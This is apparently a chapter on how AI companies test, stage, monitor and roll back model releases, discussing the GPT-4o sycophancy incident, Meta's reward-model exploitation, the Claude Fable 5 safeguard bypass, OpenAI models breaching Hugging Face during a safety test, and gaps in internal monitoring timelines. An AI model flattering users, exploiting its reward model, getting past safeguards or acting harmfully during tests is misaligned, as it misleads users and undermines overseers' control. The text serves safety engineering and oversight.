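- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", produced some unease. A few testers thought the model felt slightly off.
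- **A small A/B test** seemed to show that users liked the new version. OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidate versions. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people.

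The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI chose to act on the good test results despite its testers' doubts, and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

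OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal metrics for two days. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, a much quicker change than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the hands-on testers. He is clearly right in this case, but it's harder to know how much weight testers' doubts deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well.

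OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

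### When users prefer the fault

The A/B result was probably not a fluke. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabeled AI systems. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found a clear preference for unconditional validation.

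*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. They therefore can't easily correct for their preference for flattery.

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of approval, which the fault increases. Suppose users of the invented assistant give a thumbs-up 80% of the time when it agrees with their mistaken claim and 60% when it corrects them. Fault A turns corrections into agreement in 1% of conversations, so the overall approval rate rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points. If approval starts near 70%, a test with 100,000 rated conversations per version will usually find no significant difference. A test with about 820,000 per version has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant increase in approval for the faulty version.

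Measures of use have the same weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta sent about 10% of traffic to each new model for a week and judged it mainly by how many people engaged with the characters and how much. Seven of the eight models released after the launch raised engagement.

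These tests caught one bad model, V12. Meta used a reward model, trained to predict which replies people find more engaging, to compare V12 with its predecessor. On prompts from real users, it rated V12's replies as more engaging 70.7% of the time, but in the live test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. An A/B test can therefore expose a model that scores well offline but engages users less in practice. But a model that kept people chatting by flattering them would look like an improvement in the same test, and Meta would have to rely on its separate safety tests to stop it.

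The solution is to measure the fault directly and block any release that does badly on that measure. For Fault A, a grader would look for conversations containing a mistaken claim and check whether the assistant agreed with it, whatever rating the user gave. *SAGE* similarly excludes any prompt that does worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy before comparing how many users return the next day with each remaining prompt. This works only for faults that someone has already thought of, so a company still depends on testers to notice when something else seems wrong.

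### Slow harms and harms to a few people

Some harms take longer to develop than an A/B test lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day or were in a group without AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one. But over the three weeks they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. A 48-hour test of return visits would have measured the sycophantic AI's appeal but missed this lower satisfaction.

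Detecting an effect of that size would take about 390 people per group, and a 1% canary has far more. But the canary is too short and doesn't include survey questions about life outside the app. A company could keep a small random group on an old version for three months and survey both that group and users who get the updates. With weekly updates, though, the comparison would measure the combined effect of about 13 updates and couldn't show which one did the damage. The group on the old version would also miss three months of fixes. Fault A changes only one conversation in 100, so its effect would be much smaller than that of an AI instructed to affirm people throughout.

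Other harms affect very few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

An average can easily hide such a group. Suppose an update doubled that share to 0.14% in a test with 50,000 users per version. The number of affected users would rise from 35 to 70, and engineers would almost certainly notice the increase if they counted those users directly. But if each of the 35 additional people lowered their satisfaction rating from 5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.003 points. With a typical spread of one point between users, engineers would need about two million people per version to detect that drop.

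Netflix has a similar problem with ordinary software, where the average wait for a video can stay the same while the longest waits get worse. Lindon and colleagues' test therefore compares the whole distribution of waiting times. An AI company could likewise examine its worst conversations separately, but it would have to identify them first, and in spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

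Companies may even count these people as successes in their usage figures. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that rewards frequent use can't assume that its most frequent users are doing well.

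### Testing on people who haven't agreed

Companies don't usually ask users before putting them in a canary, whereas patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part before they receive an untested treatment. If the invented assistant's engineers pick 1% of users at random every week, each user has a 41% chance of being in at least one canary within a year. Some of the people picked will be in a crisis at the time. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update even at full release, because it expected the change to be subtle.

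One reply is that without a canary, everyone receives the untested version at once. Over three days, Fault B would reach about three people in a 1% canary and about 300 in a full release. This is a good argument for using a canary when the company would release the update anyway. It's a weaker argument for an A/B test of several candidates, most of which the company will discard, especially if the aim is to find which one brings people back most often.

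Defenders also point out that some faults appear only in real use. Google makes this argument about software in general, and OpenAI says that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone and style. The GPT-4o case only partly supports this argument. Public complaints revealed the problem quickly, but the A/B test also involved real users, and their data favored the update. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy offline, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

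OpenAI reversed the update within days, which limited the harm, but the update had already reached everyone in a service with 500 million weekly users. The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI made a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default in August. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on February 13, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and some of them protested.

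Companies could ask for volunteers, as OpenAI proposed with an opt-in "alpha" phase, but volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. Letting anyone opt out of canaries and A/B tests would be simpler. If 10% of the hypothetical assistant's users opted out, a canary drawn from 1% of the rest would still supply about 90,000 conversations a day, and the comparison would stay fair because both groups would come from the same pool.

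## Widening access in stages

A staged rollout, like a canary, gives a new version to a few people first and to more people later. The company usually chooses these groups by how much it trusts them, which product they use, or where they are, rather than at random as in a canary. When Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, for example, customers of Amazon's cloud service could use it only if their organization was on an approved list, and only in the Northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

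A company that chooses who gets a new version first loses the fair comparison that a canary provides. If staff dislike the new version, it may be worse than the old one, or staff may be harder to please than the public. In return, the company gains time. A canary might last three days, but Anthropic took about nine weeks to go from Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class, slightly longer than participants in the 2025 biology trial spent in the laboratory.

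### The usual stages

The table shows a plan that the invented assistant's engineers might follow. Until the last stage, a random half of each group keeps the previous version, which restores a fair comparison within the group.

| Stage | Conversations a day with the new version | Evidence required to begin | Soak period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | The version passes the automated suite, and monitors cover its use of tools | 1 week |
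| Opt-in testers | 50,000 | Replayed traffic and staff conversations show no serious new fault | 1 week |
| Vetted organizations | 20,000 | The company has checked who they are and can review their conversations | Until the slow evaluations finish |
| Paying users | 1 million | Fault rates are within their limits, and expert attackers have found no serious way around the safeguards | 1 week |
| Everyone | 10 million | Paying users have met no serious new fault, and engineers have rehearsed a rollback | None, but monitoring continues |

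The vetted stage is for models with dangerous abilities, so ordinary weekly updates skip it. The company learns little from this stage if it can't see how the model was used. Anthropic therefore keeps traffic on its Mythos models for 30 days by default, so it can find attacks spread over many requests, though it exempts some vetted security customers.

A soak period should last at least as long as the slowest fault that engineers hope to catch takes to appear. A week includes a weekend and gives users time to complain, but a fault that depends on months of saved memories won't appear in a one-week stage. If engineers patch a version partway through, the soak period should start again. Otherwise they could patch it on the last afternoon and release a version that nobody has used for a full day.

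Staff usually get access first because they are easy to reach and can report faults in detail. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its definition of internal use includes the use of versions with extra capabilities or weaker safety filters, so staff may be trying a different product from the one the public will get.

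### Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to about 50 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Verifying, reporting and repairing the flaws now took longer than finding them.

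The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these results, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet and that Anthropic refused to release details. If he is right about the patches, defenders had gained less from their head start than the number of discoveries suggests.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organizations on June 2. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for vetted users, but Fable 5 has classifiers that send most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

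This widening depended on new safeguards, which Anthropic had said in April would be a condition of general access. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a program that pays people for finding flaws) without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic still released the model, arguing that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible and that it could detect slow and costly ones before anyone used them widely.

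Fable 5 stayed public for three days. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could also find the flaws that, according to the researchers' report, Fable 5 had found. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

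Anthropic could have learned little about this weakness from the nine weeks its partners spent using Mythos Preview, because that model lacked Fable 5's new classifiers. To test a safeguard, a company needs a stage in which people use a version that has it.

Some abilities stay at the vetted stage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is still available only to vetted organizations, while the public gets the same underlying model with more safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

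### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. It began on June 26 with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. It ended on July 9, when OpenAI opened the models to users of ChatGPT and the Codex coding tool (Android Authority, 2026). OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without hindering ordinary work, and it planned to continue expert red-teaming during the preview.

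The US government seems to have influenced the timing more than any planned soak period did. OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request, and Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that the wider release waited until the Department of Commerce, in coordination with the White House, approved it.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. This drawback grows with every week of delay. A delay is easier to justify when the company has a particular test to finish or safeguard to repair.

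OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with its own employees, who got the model weeks before its September 3 launch. The first outside users were a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak Access program. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work separately, first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders.

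OpenAI based its decision largely on pre-launch tests. In one set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days of outside access in the first stage could reveal an obvious failure but left little time for slower tests.

### Several versions at once

An ordinary update to the invented assistant goes through four one-week stages: staff, testers, paying users and everyone. With weekly updates, four versions are live at once. When staff get version 4, testers get version 3, paying users get version 2 and everyone else gets version 1. The number of live versions is the total time in the stages divided by the time between updates. If the company held each version back for six weeks to finish a slow evaluation, then gave it to everyone for a week, seven versions would be live.

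Each version builds on the one before, so a fault in one can carry into later ones. If a tester gets a harmful reply from version 3, any of the first three updates could have caused it. If the cause is in version 1, engineers have to repair all four versions, and each repair interrupts a soak period. Some faults appear only when two updates combine. For example, version 1 might add a tool that does no harm until version 3 includes an instruction to use it more often.

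Comparing one stage with another doesn't help much, because both the versions and the people differ. This is another reason to keep half of each group on the previous version. The two halves then differ by only one update.

Google's book on software engineering, published on its Abseil site, recommends frequent releases partly because each contains few changes, so faults are easy to trace. Overlapping stages take away some of this advantage, since staff in the example use a version three updates ahead of the public's. The example company could instead send one version a month through the stages, but each would contain four weeks of changes, and users would wait longer for improvements. A reasonable compromise is to use all the stages for new training and powerful tools, and to send small edits straight to a canary.

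Urgent repairs need a faster route. If Fault B, the rare harmful reply, had already reached everyone, a repair that went through every stage would take three weeks to reach most users, and about 2,000 more people would receive a harmful reply in that time. But hurried repairs get the least testing, so engineers should reserve the faster route for rollbacks and narrow edits.

### Who is missing from the early stages

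Staff and volunteer testers are unlikely to resemble the public. They know more about how an AI model works, and they may use it mostly for their jobs. These differences affect how quickly engineers can find each of the three faults.

The earlier examples of Fault A, the rise in agreement with mistaken claims, assumed that one conversation in ten contains such a claim. If staff make such claims in only one conversation in 50, the fault would raise the share of their conversations in which the model agrees with one from 0.4% to 0.6%, and engineers would need about 19,500 graded conversations per version instead of 3,800. Staff would take two days to supply these instead of nine hours. A one-week stage should still reveal the fault before it reaches anyone outside the company, as long as engineers are measuring it.

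Fault B is harder to catch. Staff have 70,000 conversations with the new version in a week. If they trigger the fault as often as the public would, there is a 50% chance that they receive at least one harmful reply. If the fault appears only in conversations about fasting, and staff raise that subject a tenth as often as the public, the chance falls to 7%. Testers have 350,000 conversations, so their chance is 97% at the public's rate, or 83% if they discuss fasting half as often. If nobody has recognized the fault by then, paying users will receive about 70 harmful replies in the following week.

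The early stages are also unlikely to reveal Fault C, the hidden capability, because vetted users such as banks and hospitals have contracts and reputations to protect and don't attack the model. The company can safely give them early access, but it can't treat their clean record as evidence of what attackers could do, so it should add hired attackers to the group. Outside researchers can also help. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it launched a program through which they could report jailbreaks.

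The time a stage provides helps with Fault C only if someone uses it for a slow evaluation and the company waits for the result. If a six-week evaluation of version 1 begins the day staff receive it, the public still gets version 1 after three weeks, halfway through the evaluation. The company could solve this by keeping the version at the vetted stage until the evaluation ends, but it can't do that with every weekly update.

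### Releases that nobody can undo

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot suspend the model, because people can keep and share their copies. Publishing the weights is an irreversible last stage, so the company should finish its slow evaluations first.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes several possible stages before full publication. A developer can give a small group access first, or run part of the model on users' devices and keep the rest on its own servers. Researchers don't yet know how easily someone could steal the part kept on the servers. A third option, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is practical only for models far smaller than today's leading ones.

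In 2019, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages because it was worried that the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, could be used for things like fake news and spam. It published a small version with 124 million weights in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion weights in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed in model size rather than in who had access. Two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so the last three months of delay protected the public less than OpenAI had intended.

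### Harm before the first stage

A staged rollout does not prevent harm that a model does before people outside the company use it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios reported. He argues that a capable model with harmful aims of its own would already cause damage during training or internal tests, and he wants outside testing to start during training.

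OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards then on its public service would have prevented the breach. If so, the internal test was less protected than the public service, the reverse of what a staged rollout assumes. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, in which a model still in development hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company made a configuration mistake.

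These cases support Hobbhahn's claim that harm can come before release. Release still matters, because Fault A harms nobody until people talk to the assistant, and a criminal can't misuse a model without access to it. Hobbhahn's argument applies mainly to models that can do serious damage on their own, especially by hacking.

OpenAI responded by slowing its own development. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its research systems. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company was pausing internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and did smaller runs first to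 collect evidence about the model's behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI also expanded its internal monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Harmful activity could therefore continue for an hour. In Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September, OpenAI was describing monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically,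 which should shorten the delay.

On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. In effect, OpenAI applied a staged rollout to training, with small runs first and the large one after the new requirements were in place. But OpenAI set those requirements and judged for itself whether it had met them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that outsiders generally know much less about these internal decisions than about public releases. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for plans and reports on the risks of internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a company may never release some of the models it uses internally. Tests tied to a public launch would miss those models, so companies also need to set requirements for internal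 use, including secure test environments, working monitors and, if Hobbhahn is right, outside testers during training.

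## Monitoring production and rolling back

Some faults will get through the test suite, the canary and every stage of a rollout. The company then has to notice the fault in the live service and return users to an earlier version. If a fault occurs in a share *r* of conversations, the service handles *N* conversations a day, and the faulty version receives a share *s* of them for *t* days, the expected number of bad conversations is

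*r* × *N* × *s* × *t*.

Fault B, the rare harmful reply, would produce about 300 cases in three days at full release and about 3 in a 1% canary. Once a version has reached everyone, engineers can reduce the number of cases only by shortening *t*, the time they take to notice the fault, decide what to do and restore the old version.

### Where warnings come from

Graders that label live conversations are the most direct source of monitoring data. A random sample of 10,000 conversations a day is enough to reveal Fault A, the increased agreement with mistaken claims, but it would contain a case of Fault B only once every ten days. Engineers who want to catch rare faults therefore have to grade nearly all the traffic.

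A grader's fault count can also rise because users have started asking different things, and fault rates vary a good deal even while a single model is in use. Engineers can check for this by sending the same test prompts to the live service every day. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service chatbots that reruns its whole test suite daily and treats any newly failing test as a sign that the model has changed. The system then drafts a repaired prompt for a person to review.

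*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for such comparisons: the share of a fixed set of requests on which two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, refusing or taking an action. If 50 of 5,000 requests switch from refusal to an answer, the measure is 1%, and engineers know which 50 replies to read. The measure misses changes in an answer's content. Fault A would leave it at zero, because the assistant answers the user both before and after the update. Engineers therefore also need to score whether the answers are correct.

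User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but they are often vague, and people seldom complain about a fault they enjoy, such as flattery. A report is much more useful if it automatically includes the model version, settings and server that produced the reply.

The signals are most informative in combination.

| Graders on live traffic | Fixed prompts | User reports | Likely explanation |
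|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Users are asking different things, or the fault lies outside the fixed prompts |
| Worse | Worse | Any | The model or its software has changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | The fault is one that nobody measures, or it affects only some servers |

These are first guesses, and practice is still unsettled. At three workshops on monitoring deployed AI held by NIST, the US standards institute, participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on how to do it (NIST, 2026).

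### Setting an alarm

Engineers have to choose how large a change should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms from chance variation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, a branch of statistics concerned with detecting a shift quickly while limiting false alarms.

One of its oldest methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose a perfect grader checks 10,000 conversations a day and normally finds 200 in which the assistant agrees with a mistaken claim. If *x* is today's count, engineers update a running total *S* by the rule

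*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − 210).

On normal days the count averages less than 210, so the total stays near zero. If the alarm goes off when *S* passes 60, chance will trigger it once every several years. Fault A adds about 90 on its first day and will usually trigger the alarm that day. A rise to only 2.2% adds about 10 a day and triggers it after about a week. A limit on each day's count, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about a month to detect that smaller rise, because it ignores earlier days.

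These figures apply when the count varies only by chance. Real traffic also varies with weekends, school terms and news events, so engineers should set the limits from several months of their own data.

### Why most alarms about a rare fault are false

Suppose a grader recognizes 90% of Fault B's harmful replies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other conversations. At full release it checks 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain the fault. It finds 90 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. If *p* is the share of conversations with the fault, *c* the share of those that the grader catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

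*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.001) ≈ 0.9%.

At five minutes per flagged conversation, human review would take about 840 hours a day, which would require more than 100 full-time staff. Reviewers would probably start to skim, because they would read 111 innocent conversations for every real case.

Counting the flags doesn't help either. The update raises the daily number from about 10,000 to 10,090, but chance moves it up or down by about 100, so the increase is too small to detect.

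The company can make the problem manageable by sending only the flagged conversations for a second review by a slower, more capable model, which would be too expensive to run on all the traffic. The table assumes that this model also recognizes 90% of the real cases it sees.

| | Real cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first grader | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
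| After a second review that wrongly keeps 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After a second review that wrongly keeps 10% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

In the better case, people have 181 conversations to read, which takes about 15 hours. The daily count also becomes informative, because it rises from 100 to 181 when the update goes live, while random variation is only about 10.

The worse case may be closer to the truth, because the first grader's false alarms are the conversations that look most like the fault, such as one in which a doctor asks about dangerous fasting. The second model may wrongly flag them too. The two models should therefore differ as much as possible. For example, the first could read only the reply while the second reads the whole conversation.

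Nobody will review the ten cases that the first-stage grader misses, so engineers should set it to flag too much rather than too little. To measure how often it misses the fault, they can add a few hundred invented examples to its queue every day and count how many it flags. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations isn't practical, because with about one case per million, they would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

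### Finding faults that nobody has listed

A grader needs a description of the fault it is checking for, but nobody has described Fault B when version 1 goes live. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's three-step method for looking for new faults through users' reactions.

1. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, such as frustration, repeated corrections or growing distress.
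2. The judges work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quote the evidence.
3. They group similar cases, so that researchers see patterns instead of single complaints.

In one conversation, a user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background. The user grew impatient, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it couldn't work that way. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and then reported that the macro had deleted all their data. A grader reading only the macro would have had trouble seeing the problem, because the code was wrong only in that it didn't do what the user had meant.

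Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. Reading those conversations is modestly better than reading conversations at random, so most of the method's value comes from the judges' reasoning and the grouping. As a check, Sheahan used the method to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and it detected differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone.

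More capable judges found more of the real problems, and their severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But misbehavior was more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of the judges' flags would be correct in production.

The method works only if the fault bothers users. A user flattered by Fault A will usually leave the conversation happier, and other victims are not in the conversation. In Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped one user try to make a girl cry and polished another's message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judges noticed because the users seemed upset, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch" in the second case. They would probably have missed a scammer who seemed cheerful.

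Fault B is a better target. Suppose half of users let the company analyze their conversations, and a third of those who get the harmful reply react visibly. The judges would then have about 17 similar cases a day to group. After seeing these cases, researchers can write a grader for them.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the complaints to three faults in the software and hardware settings used to serve the models. The company says it never lowers quality in response to high demand.

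The earliest problem began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its software mistakenly sent them some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misdirected, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because the software tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

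On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. As a result, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

A repair exposed the remaining bug. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, it replaced the workaround with what it believed was a proper fix. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. Without it, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. These failures depended on irrelevant details, including whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next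 time.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. It removed the faulty setting on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4. The routing correction took until September 16 to reach all its own services and Google's cloud. Anthropic undid the late-August change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

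Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small canary groups. These failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still succeed after a bad step. Averages can also hide this kind of fault. Suppose the wrong servers cut the share of tasks Sonnet 4 completed from 70% to 50%. If 0.8% of requests went to those servers, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need about 1.3 million tasks before and after the change to detect the drop reliably. If 16% did, they would still need about 3,300. Had they grouped ordinary requests by the type of server that answered them, they would have needed only about 90 tasks from each type.

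Privacy rules slowed the investigation as well. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones users haven't reported, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

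Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and began work on tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. Continuous tests would have helped most with the routing error, which existed only in the live service. Despite these measures, the problems in Claude Code the following spring again took weeks to diagnose.

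### Checking a service from outside

Many companies build products on models they reach through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. These companies can't see the provider's internal monitoring, and the model may change without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. Eight published changelogs, but few of these recorded changes in the behavior of existing models. None let outsiders verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months.

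*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that customers should treat a hosted model like any other outside software and control when they adopt a new version. As evidence that hosted models change silently, it cites a drop in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly, from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. This example is weaker than it looks because the study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labeled as different.

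Running a full benchmark every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favored each one. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these numbers slightly. They also vary when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compare averages of several replies from two periods. They then repeatedly shuffle the replies from both periods into two random groups to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

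*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its text output. This is useful because only 23% of the services checked return log probabilities. The first step is to find prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With its randomness set to the minimum, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

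The table compares these methods with two older ones. The accuracy score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Asking 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of longer replies | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
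| Using tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from a separate experiment with a slightly different set of models, so small differences in accuracy mean little. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion weights.

On real services, the log-probability method found 37 suspected changes while monitoring 189 endpoints for more than four months (an endpoint is one model at one provider). Almost all involved models with published weights, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. The tied-prompt method found eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one.

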